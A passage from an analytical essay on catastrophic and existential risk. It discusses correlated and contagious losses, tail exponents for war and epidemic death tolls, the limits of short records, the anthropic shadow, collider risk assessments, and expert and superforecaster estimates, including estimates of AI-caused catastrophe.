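Losses average out only if the size of each event is also limited. In world A, no single disaster kills more than 0.1 percent of humanity. If the sizes of events had a fat tail, one event could outweigh all the rest, even if all the events were independent. Links between places are therefore only one source of extreme totals, which matters when interpreting the records of wars and epidemics.

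### Shared causes, contagion and shared suppliers

The volcano Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in April 1815 and cooled much of the northern hemisphere. Harvests failed the next year in both New England and western Europe. Both regions depended on the same summer weather, so their harvests failed together without the failure spreading from one region to the other.

Unlike the one in world B, a shared cause rarely strikes every region. In a third world, C, one year in ten is a drought year. In a drought year each region has a 10 percent chance of disaster, independent of the others, and in other years there is no danger. The average is still one regional disaster a year, but the chance that ten or more regions suffer in the same year is 5.5 percent, higher than in either of the other worlds. The chance that half of them do is practically zero.

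Contagion can link places that have no cause in common. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in all, counting itself:

R = 0.5: 2 cases

R = 0.9: 10 cases

R = 0.99: 100 cases

If R is above 1, an outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. A small increase in contact can therefore turn a local outbreak into a worldwide one, while the risk to any one person at the start hardly changes. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb criticises people who compared the danger of Covid-19 in early 2020 with that of drowning in a swimming pool. The comparison may have been correct for one person, but a drowning does not cause more drownings, so if a thousand people have died, swimming pools are very unlikely to be the cause.

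Places can also depend on the same supplier or technology. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. Copies of a single AI model could similarly share a fault.

Using several suppliers helps less than one might expect. Suppose four suppliers each serve 25 regions, and each supplier has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The table compares this arrangement with the three worlds. Every row averages one stricken region a year.

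| | No region suffers | Ten or more suffer | Fifty or more suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A (independent) | 37% | 8 in 100 million | practically zero |
| World C (drought years) | 90% | 5.5% | practically zero |
| Four suppliers | 96% | 3.9% | 6 in 10,000 |
| World B (one shared disaster) | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Moving from one supplier to four makes a failure in ten or more regions about four times as likely, because any of the four can fail. It makes a failure in half the regions much less likely, and the probability of a failure in all 100 is only 1 in 100 million. Four suppliers are therefore the better choice for someone who wants to avoid ruin, but not for someone who mainly fears losing ten regions at once.

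### How links absorb small shocks and transmit large ones

So far the links have been fixed, but in practice a link may carry one shock and stop another. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, analysed how losses spread between banks that lend to each other. They found that dense links make the system more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile once shocks pass a certain size.

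A simplified version with ten banks shows why. Each bank has $10 million of capital, and one of them makes a bad investment.

1. The bank covers the loss from its own capital. If the loss is $10 million or more, the bank fails.
2. Any loss beyond $10 million falls in equal parts on the banks that lent to it.
3. Those banks cover their part from their own capital, and fail if it uses up everything they have.
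4. Losses that no bank can cover fall on depositors.

In one arrangement, the banks form five separate pairs, and each bank has lent only to its partner. In another, every bank has lent to all nine others.

| First bank's loss | Failures among five separate pairs | Failures when all ten are linked |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| $40 million | 2 | 1 |
| $110 million | 2 | 10 |

A bank that loses $40 million passes on $30 million. In a pair, its partner has to take all of it and fails. When all ten banks are linked, each of the other nine loses $3.3 million and survives. A bank that loses $110 million passes on $100 million, or $11.1 million to each of the nine, which is more than they have. Linking all ten banks therefore prevents a second failure after the medium loss but makes the whole system fail after the large one, whereas no more than two banks ever fail when they are in separate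 pairs.

*Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) reports the same pattern from a different model by Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia. These theoretical results show that links can both protect and endanger, but finding the size at which protection turns into danger requires data on real banks, or on real trade in food and medicine.

### Large cascades from a single small failure

In the bank example, only a large loss does great damage. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) offers an explanation for how a small shock can, in rare cases, start a large cascade. The model is a network of randomly linked members, which might be firms, power stations or countries. A member fails permanently once the share of its neighbours that have failed exceeds a threshold. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) sets out the procedure, which works as follows if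 the threshold is 22 percent.

1. One member, chosen at random, fails.
2. A neighbour with four links has now lost 25 percent of its neighbours, so it fails too. A neighbour with ten links has lost only 10 percent and survives.
3. Each new failure counts against further neighbours. The member with ten links fails if it loses two more, because 30 percent is above the threshold.
4. The cascade ends when no surviving member is above the threshold.

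If a member fails when at least 22 percent of its neighbours have failed, a single failed neighbour can bring down only members with four links or fewer. Network theorists call these members vulnerable. If members have fewer than about one link each on average, the network is split into separate fragments and a cascade cannot travel far. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes how vulnerable members form larger clusters as the number of links grows, until most of the network is one vulnerable cluster. A single failure can then spread through almost the whole network.

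With still more links, the danger falls again. Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, explains that members then have so many stable neighbours that a few failures cannot bring them down. In the simplest case, the survey *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) puts the upper limit of the dangerous range at an average of 1 divided by the threshold, or about 4.5 links per member for a threshold of 22 percent.

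Near this limit, a single random failure brought down an entire simulated network of 10,000 members in a small percentage of runs, even though every run started with a failure of the same size. A long record of failures that stayed small is therefore poor evidence that the next one will stay small.

Additional trading partners can protect a country from the failure of one of them, but additional travel partners give it no similar protection from a virus. According to the same survey, an infection spreads widely when its transmission rate is above 1 divided by the average number of links, so in that model each additional contact lowers the rate needed for an epidemic. When nothing else changes, a more connected world is therefore at greater risk from infectious disease, but not necessarily from other dangers.

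### Three defences that must all fail

A disaster has to spread a long way before it threatens everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages and match each with a layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive even if it does. The chance of extinction is a product:

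P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, given that it starts) × P(it kills everyone, given that it is global)

Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 20 percent chance of starting this century. If it starts, there is a 5 percent chance that nobody contains it, and in that case a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone.

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The EA Forum's *Defense in depth* points out that halving any one of the three numbers halves the result. Cutting the chance of a start from 20 to 10 percent has the same effect as cutting the last number from 1 to 0.5 percent. Which layer to strengthen therefore depends on which number takes the fewest resources to halve.

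In this example, the chance that the disaster becomes global is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent, which is a hundred times the chance that it kills everyone. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that natural threats are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. It finds much more uncertainty about threats of human origin. Nuclear war and pandemics could both be catastrophic, but the review finds it unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

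The last two numbers are conditional, and easy to get wrong if estimated carelessly. Response may fail only 5 percent of the time in peace. But if the disaster is a pathogen released during a war that has already closed laboratories and hospitals, response might fail half the time, which raises the result to 1 in 1,000. Defences can therefore depend on one another, just as regions can. Links between places mainly affect the middle number, because both harm and aid travel along them.

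### What a power law implies

Records of wars and epidemics show how large such events have become in practice. Researchers often describe the tail of these records with a power law:

P(deaths > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

Here m is the size of the smallest event that counts, and a is the tail exponent, with a lower exponent meaning a fatter tail. If a = 0.5 and m = 1,000 deaths, then out of 1,000 events, about 316 kill more than 10,000 people, 100 kill more than 100,000, 32 kill more than a million and 10 kill more than 10 million.

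Each step up multiplies the size by ten but divides the number of events by only about three. Events that kill between 1 million and 10 million people therefore cause about three times as many deaths in total as events that kill between 100,000 and 1 million. If the exponent were 1, every tenfold range of sizes would contribute the same total, and if it were higher, the small events would contribute the most.

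With an exponent of 1 or less, the average would be infinite if death tolls had no upper limit. They do have one, because no event can kill more people than exist. Cutting the example off at eight billion deaths gives the share of all expected deaths that comes from events killing more than 80 million people:

(√8,000,000,000 − √80,000,000) / (√8,000,000,000 − √1,000) = 0.90

Only about one event in 300 is that large, but these events account for 90 percent of the expected deaths. Events kill about 2.8 million people on average, but half kill fewer than about 4,000. An estimate of the average based on 50 typical events would probably be far too low.

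*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with people's heights. If heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

### Wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. They fitted a curve to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and obtained a tail exponent of about 0.67. Because a conflict cannot kill more people than are alive, they fitted the curve on a stretched scale, where a death toll equal to the world's population is infinite, and then converted the results back.

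After adjusting past death tolls to the present population, they compared two averages for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths. The average in the record was 17.7 million deaths, while the fitted curve implied an average of 36.9 million. The curve includes wars larger than any that have happened, so its average depends on the assumption that the same pattern continues beyond the record.

The historical death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. Historians also group many campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which turns several smaller events into one enormous one. Cirillo and Taleb therefore refitted the curve 100,000 times, each time leaving out up to 10 percent of the larger conflicts at random. The exponent stayed below 1 in over 99 percent of cases.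 This is good evidence that random errors do not create the fat tail, but the test would not detect a bias that affects most ancient wars in the same direction.

Clauset's data are narrower and more reliable. They cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and count only battle deaths. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53 fits well. If the risk has not changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) is 43 percent in any century.

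Scholars disagree about whether the risk of large wars has changed. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others argue that war has declined, and point to the absence of war between major powers since 1945. Between 1823 and 1939 a large war, which Clauset defines as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 the average interval was 12.8 years. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a period at least as peaceful. The calm would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant. The risk may still have fallen, since the test has little power to detect a moderate change.

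A fat tail in war deaths does not by itself show that links between places cause it. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to examine whether wars become large by starting with heavy fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. They found that escalation is essential for a war to become very large. In a given year, fighting is about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly, and two or three escalations in a row turn a small war into a huge one. This process multiplies deaths over time and could happen inside one country.

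The same study contains some evidence that confinement matters. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. Since 1946, the average war between states has killed about 93,000 people in battle and the average civil war about 21,000, although the civil wars lasted longer. This fits premise 2, but the evidence on escalation between states is thin because it comes from 97 yearly changes in 18 wars.

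### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, analysed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The Black Death, the sixth-century plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for about 74 percent of the deaths in their table. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62.

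That estimate is based on only 25 epidemics, and its standard error allows exponents from roughly 0.4 to 1.7. The data therefore do not exclude a tail with a finite average even without an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb accept this possibility but think epidemics would still be extremely erratic.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 death tolls and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits them equally well. A log-normal distribution always has a finite average, and its tail eventually falls faster than a power law. When Corral simulated 72 log-normal death tolls, they passed the same graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. The power-law exponent also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, as it would if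 the death tolls were log-normal. The log-normal did significantly better than the power law except when he restricted the data to the 21 largest epidemics.

Corral's objection is sound, but it changes less than the theoretical difference suggests. The log-normal curve he fitted implies an average of roughly 25 million deaths per epidemic if one ignores the upper limit, about five times the average in the record. On either curve, the largest epidemics cause most of the deaths. The curves differ more for epidemics larger than any on record, where the power law gives higher probabilities and there are no data to decide between them.

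Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger record, with 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and obtained a tail exponent of 0.71. The four estimates are fairly close.

| Record | Events | What it measures | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 565 | All deaths | 0.67 |
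| Wars between states, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 95 | Battle deaths | 0.53 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 72 | All deaths | 0.62 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | 395 | Deaths per year as a share of population | 0.71 |

Marani and colleagues let the rate at which epidemics begin change over time. They estimated that around 1918, an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza would occur about once in 91 years. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, it would occur once in 400 years. The estimated risk fell by about three-quarters while the world became far more connected, which at first seems to contradict premise 2.

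However, the result shows little about how links between places affect the risk. The study assumes that the distribution of intensity stayed the same, and estimates it from epidemics that ended before mass air travel. The calculated risk therefore changes only with the number of epidemics. It leaves out any effect of flights in making each epidemic more likely to become worldwide, or of vaccines in making that less likely. The researchers also warn that environmental change may triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the interval to about 127 years.

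In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity can be expected within 12,000 years on average. By their measure, the 1918 influenza killed about 0.6 percent of humanity a year. Extending the curve from there to more than half of humanity is a guess, because nobody has observed that part of the tail.

### How large was Covid-19?

Covid-19 is the best-documented pandemic, yet estimates of its death toll differ by a factor of three. Countries reported about 5.4 million deaths from it by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre, estimated about 18 million. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full as well as those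 who died of the infection, and the totals rely on estimates for countries that do not register most deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb's table, compiled in April 2020, lists Covid-19 with 133,500 deaths. With 15 million deaths, it would have been the sixth-largest epidemic in the table.

The estimated rarity of such a pandemic also depends on the death toll used. Marani and colleagues used reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year, and calculated that a pandemic of this intensity comes once in 59 years. With the World Health Organization's estimate of about 7.5 million a year, the same curve gives an interval of roughly 120 years. The researchers suggest that without government measures, deaths might have been up to eight times the reported number, which would correspond to once in 209 years, still too often to ignore.

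### What limits the tail

Links between places also save lives. The review *No Place to Hide* looked at which places would cope best with nuclear war, asteroids and comets, large eruptions, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic storms and pandemics. It found none resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, partly because it is isolated and can grow its own food, which are among the most common advantages. But even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. A country that cut its links to keep out a virus would lose some of the help it would need if its harvest failed.

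For most failures, trade and aid probably do more good than harm. In the bank example, links protected the other nine banks from every loss below $100 million. Links make the extreme total more likely only if shocks large enough to overwhelm the shared reserves happen often enough to matter. If there were many medium shocks and no very large ones, links would make extreme losses less likely.

Rarity is a reason to give large events less weight only if their frequency falls faster than their size grows. This is true of road accidents, so preventing ordinary crashes saves far more lives than preventing the few that kill dozens. In all four estimates for wars and epidemics, frequency falls more slowly than size grows. How much more slowly is uncertain, because each record contains few large events and the estimates could be too high or too low.

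The upper limit on deaths rules out an infinite average but still allows extreme losses. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the limit for wars from 7.2 to 9 billion deaths, the average for large conflicts rose from 36.9 to 40.4 million. The deadliest conflict in their data relative to population, in China during the Three Kingdoms period, killed at most 19 percent of humanity over several decades. They note that a war involving the Romans could hardly have reached Australia or the Americas, while a war today could spread to every continent. If they are right, the old records come from a time when wars had practically no chance of reaching the upper limit, and today's tail may be fatter than one estimated from those records.

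Premise 2 therefore needs to be narrower. For the same expected loss, harms that share a cause or spread between most regions are more likely to reach a total far above the average, provided the links between regions can transmit shocks too large for trade, aid and other reserves to absorb. There is good evidence that infectious disease meets this condition, and fairly good evidence that wars between states do. Anyone applying the premise to another hazard has to identify the link and show how large a shock it can transmit.

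## Why evidence about global harms is often weaker

Premise 3 is that people judge global harms on weaker evidence than local harms. So far, worlds A and B have had a stated risk of exactly 1 percent a year. Suppose instead that the inhabitants of both worlds don't know this figure and have to estimate it from fifty years of records.

### What fifty years of records can show

In world A, each region counts as a separate trial every year, so fifty years in 100 regions give 5,000 trials. In world B, the whole planet counts as one trial a year, so the same period gives only 50.

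World A: 50 × 100 × 0.01 = 50 expected disasters

World B: 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 expected disasters

World A will usually have between 36 and 64 disasters, so its inhabitants will estimate the risk at 0.7 to 1.3 percent a year. World B has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of going fifty years without a disaster, and a 9 percent chance of having two or more. It has a 31 percent chance of having exactly one, in which case its inhabitants would estimate the risk at 2 percent a year. They cannot get the correct figure of 1 percent from a fifty-year record, because that would require an average of one disaster per hundred years, or half a disaster in fifty.

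A record without a global disaster is also compatible with very different risks. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of fifty years without a disaster would be 95 percent, and at 5 percent a year it would still be about one in 13.

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a clean record. If an event has not happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the risk p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

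(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Fifty clean years in world B give a bound of 3/50, or 6 percent a year, which is six times the true risk. A risk above 6 percent would rarely have left the record clean, but that doesn't make 6 percent a good estimate. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 300 clean years in world B, but only three clean years across all 100 regions in world A.

The same rule applies to nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Seventy-seven years without one give an upper bound of 3/77, or about 4 percent, on the yearly risk. At that rate, a war within a century would be almost certain, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether the situation is very dangerous or fairly safe. The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is hard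 to believe when the period includes the Cuban missile crisis.

For natural hazards, the record is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate limits on the natural extinction rate from the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the yearly extinction rate is constant at μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humanity would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 87,000, and less than a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The rule of three gives 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000, which lies between the two.

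This bound covers only dangers that early humans faced. For nuclear war, engineered pathogens and human-caused climate change, the record is a few decades long.

### No second planet for comparison

Records also help people learn what works, if some places try a measure and others do not. Suppose a new defence halves the risk of disaster. In world A, 50 regions could adopt it while the other 50 wait. Over fifty years, the expected number of disasters would be 25 in the unprotected regions and 12 or 13 in the protected ones, a difference large enough to notice.

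In world B, the defence protects everyone or no one, so the inhabitants can only compare the fifty years before its introduction with the fifty years after. The expected number of disasters is 0.5 in the earlier period and 0.25 in the later one. There is a 47 percent chance that neither period has a disaster, in which case the inhabitants learn almost nothing about whether the defence works.

Global harms are also harder to learn about by trial and error. After a fire or an earthquake, a city can change its building rules, and other cities can copy them without suffering the same losses. World A has about one disaster a year, and 99 other regions can learn from each one. World B gets its first lesson only after a disaster kills 800 million people, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

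Smaller events of the same kind can partly fill the gap in evidence. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking whether a theory of large disasters also predicts the right number of small, common ones. This works well when large and small events obey the same physics, as impacts by rocks from space do. It works less well for epidemics, as the dispute over the shape of the tail of their distribution showed.

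### The disasters nobody could have recorded

A disaster that killed everyone would have left no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, therefore argue that past frequencies understate the risk of events that could have ended human evolution. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the range of catastrophes that observers cannot find in their own recent past.

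Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Assume that such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Now imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth after a million years:

- On 500 planets there was no eruption, and all 500 have people.
- On the other 500 there was an eruption, and only 50 still have people.

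People live on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody ever survived an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history is no guide to events that would be certain to wipe out humanity.

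They apply the argument to asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, where estimates rely on traces found on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth is largely free of this problem. Astronomers can count the asteroids now in orbit and the stars exploding in other galaxies, and neither count depends on whether Earth has avoided a catastrophe.

Survivorship could also make a hazard seem more common than it is. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković suggests that only an asteroid within a narrow range of sizes could have caused the mass extinction that led to humans. If so, humans would find such an impact in their past even if impacts of that size were extremely rare.

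In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic about Toba but rejects the conclusion. People are more likely to exist on planets where deadly eruptions are rare, so their existence is evidence that the risk is low. He argues that this exactly cancels the bias in the record.

For example, suppose there are also 1,000 calmer planets where the chance of an eruption is 10 percent, and nobody knows which kind of planet they live on.

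| | Risky planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

Someone who finds no past eruption lives on one of 1,400 planets, of which 900 are calm, so the chance of living on a calm one is 64 percent. A visitor from a perfectly safe planet who inspects one of these 1,400 will get the same answer. Someone who finds a past eruption should think a risky planet five times as likely as a calm one, because survivors find eruptions on 50 risky planets and 10 calm ones. The visitor, who also sees the dead planets, compares 500 with 100 and gets the same ratio. Survivors therefore don't need to correct their estimates. The factor of 5.5 is the gap that someone who already knew the risk was 50 percent should expect between that risk and the record.

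The shadow returns if people treat their own existence as certain whatever the risk. Suppose there are so many planets that some will have people even if all are risky. Among people at the same stage of history, 91 percent will find no eruption in their past if every planet is risky, and 99 percent will find none if every planet is calm, so finding none would be almost no evidence of safety.

Thomas expects his view on this point to be controversial, but it looks stronger than the opposing one. For example, someone who survives ten rounds of a game that is either deadly or harmless has good reason to think it harmless, even though they could not have observed their own death.

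The practical effect may be small in any case. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a species that becomes capable of science through a single chance step. Even when that step took an extremely long time on average, their upper bounds on the extinction rate less than doubled. If extinction were frequent, the few species that reached science would have done so early and would have only a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence that the extinction rate is low, unless science always takes the same very long time to develop, which they think implausible.

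The anthropic shadow also applies only to disasters that leave few or no survivors. Nine in ten people survive World B's disaster and can record what happened, so the anthropic shadow cannot explain why evidence about most global harms is weak.

### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

Where records are too short, scientists calculate probabilities from theory. Ord and colleagues point out that the result is only the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The chance of the catastrophe is then

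P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000.

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this estimate.

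Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

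A flaw can lie in the calculation, the model or the theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954, American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from within.

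This supports premise 3, since very low estimates, when wrong, are mostly too low. If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher but only very slightly lower. The same reasoning gives little reason to raise an estimate of 10 percent.

Local risk calculations contain mistakes too, but records expose many of them. If engineers calculate that a type of lift fails once in a billion journeys and it really fails once in a million, accidents will soon reveal the error. A mistaken calculation about the end of the world can go uncorrected until the disaster happens, when correcting it would no longer help.

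The least certain term in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is still one in a billion, the overall estimate stays at one in a billion, but if it is 1 in 10, the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what number to use.

They also consider the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities balance. This is a good answer for pencils, but it is less useful for a new technology with a speculative mechanism for causing harm, because people can disagree about whether the mechanism is plausible.

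### The collider assessments

People feared that the Brookhaven collider might create an exotic material called strange matter. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon and the stars still exist. Two groups of physicists used this fact to derive upper bounds on the risk.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects to what they concluded from the bounds. Like a clean record under the rule of three, the Moon's survival rules out high risks and leaves all the lower ones open. One group's main bound for the collider's planned ten years was 1 in 50 million, and the other group's most cautious one was 1 in 100,000. With six billion people alive at the time, the highest expected losses these bounds allow are

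6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 deaths

6,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 60,000 deaths

A bound on risk that allows for 60,000 expected deaths is not enough to show that an experiment is safe. Nobody estimated that the collider would kill that many people on average, and the true risk may have been zero.

Both groups made claims that their own numbers did not support. One wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the bound did not rule out that the Earth would probably be destroyed. The first version of the other group's paper included a bound of 1 in 10,000 and said this left a comfortable margin of error. The group removed the remark after Kent criticised it. They went on to say that theoretical arguments against dangerous strange matter were convincing enough alone. Kent did not try to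 put a number on those arguments, but he wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed such an experiment.

Ord and colleagues examined the possible errors inside the calculation. One of the analyses needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

This is far larger than the risk that the analysis reported. They also describe what they regard as a real flaw. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even in a dangerous universe, the lucky survivors would see that the Earth had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with data on when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. But their objection is another case of the anthropic shadow, so if Thomas is right that the shadow does not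 distort the evidence, the original argument did not have this flaw.

A later assessment of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Any black holes made in the collider should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced similar ones without harm. If they were stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three such arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. These arguments share some physics, so the chance that they all fail is probably higher.

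The collider has since run without disaster. By the rule of three, even fifteen harmless years would only rule out an annual risk above 20 percent, so confidence in its safety still depends on the physics.

### How far apart the experts are

When neither records nor theory can establish a probability, people ask experts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in areas such as nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants completed four stages over four months and had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

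The organisers asked separately about extinction and catastrophe, as the economist Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The overall results below come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for AI come from 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

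| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for catastrophe is about twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction is six times as high, so the groups disagree more about the outcome that nobody has ever observed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion, which was supposed to bring the groups together, failed to do so, even though participants could win money and had months to persuade each other.

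The disagreement doesn't show which group is wrong. People who already worry about a danger may be more likely to become experts on it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may be poor preparation for judging something unprecedented.

Their later performance has not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Both underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be. Forecasters'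 accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. But the rule would never predict an unprecedented catastrophe, so success on such questions is weak evidence of an ability to forecast extreme risks.

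Even waiting until 2100 would not help much in judging which group forecast better, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity does not survive. The superforecasters gave survival a 99 percent chance and the experts gave it 94 percent, so survival would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by a ratio of 99 to 94.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports answers that AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe (defined as in the tournament) by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent. Much of the uncertainty about the risk therefore comes from not knowing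 how fast AI will develop.

The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62 percent chance and superforecasters 70 percent. The odds implied by these answers differ by a factor of about 1.4. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different participants and asked about different periods, but it fits the idea that people agree more about harms closer to ordinary experience.

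### Local harms with thin records

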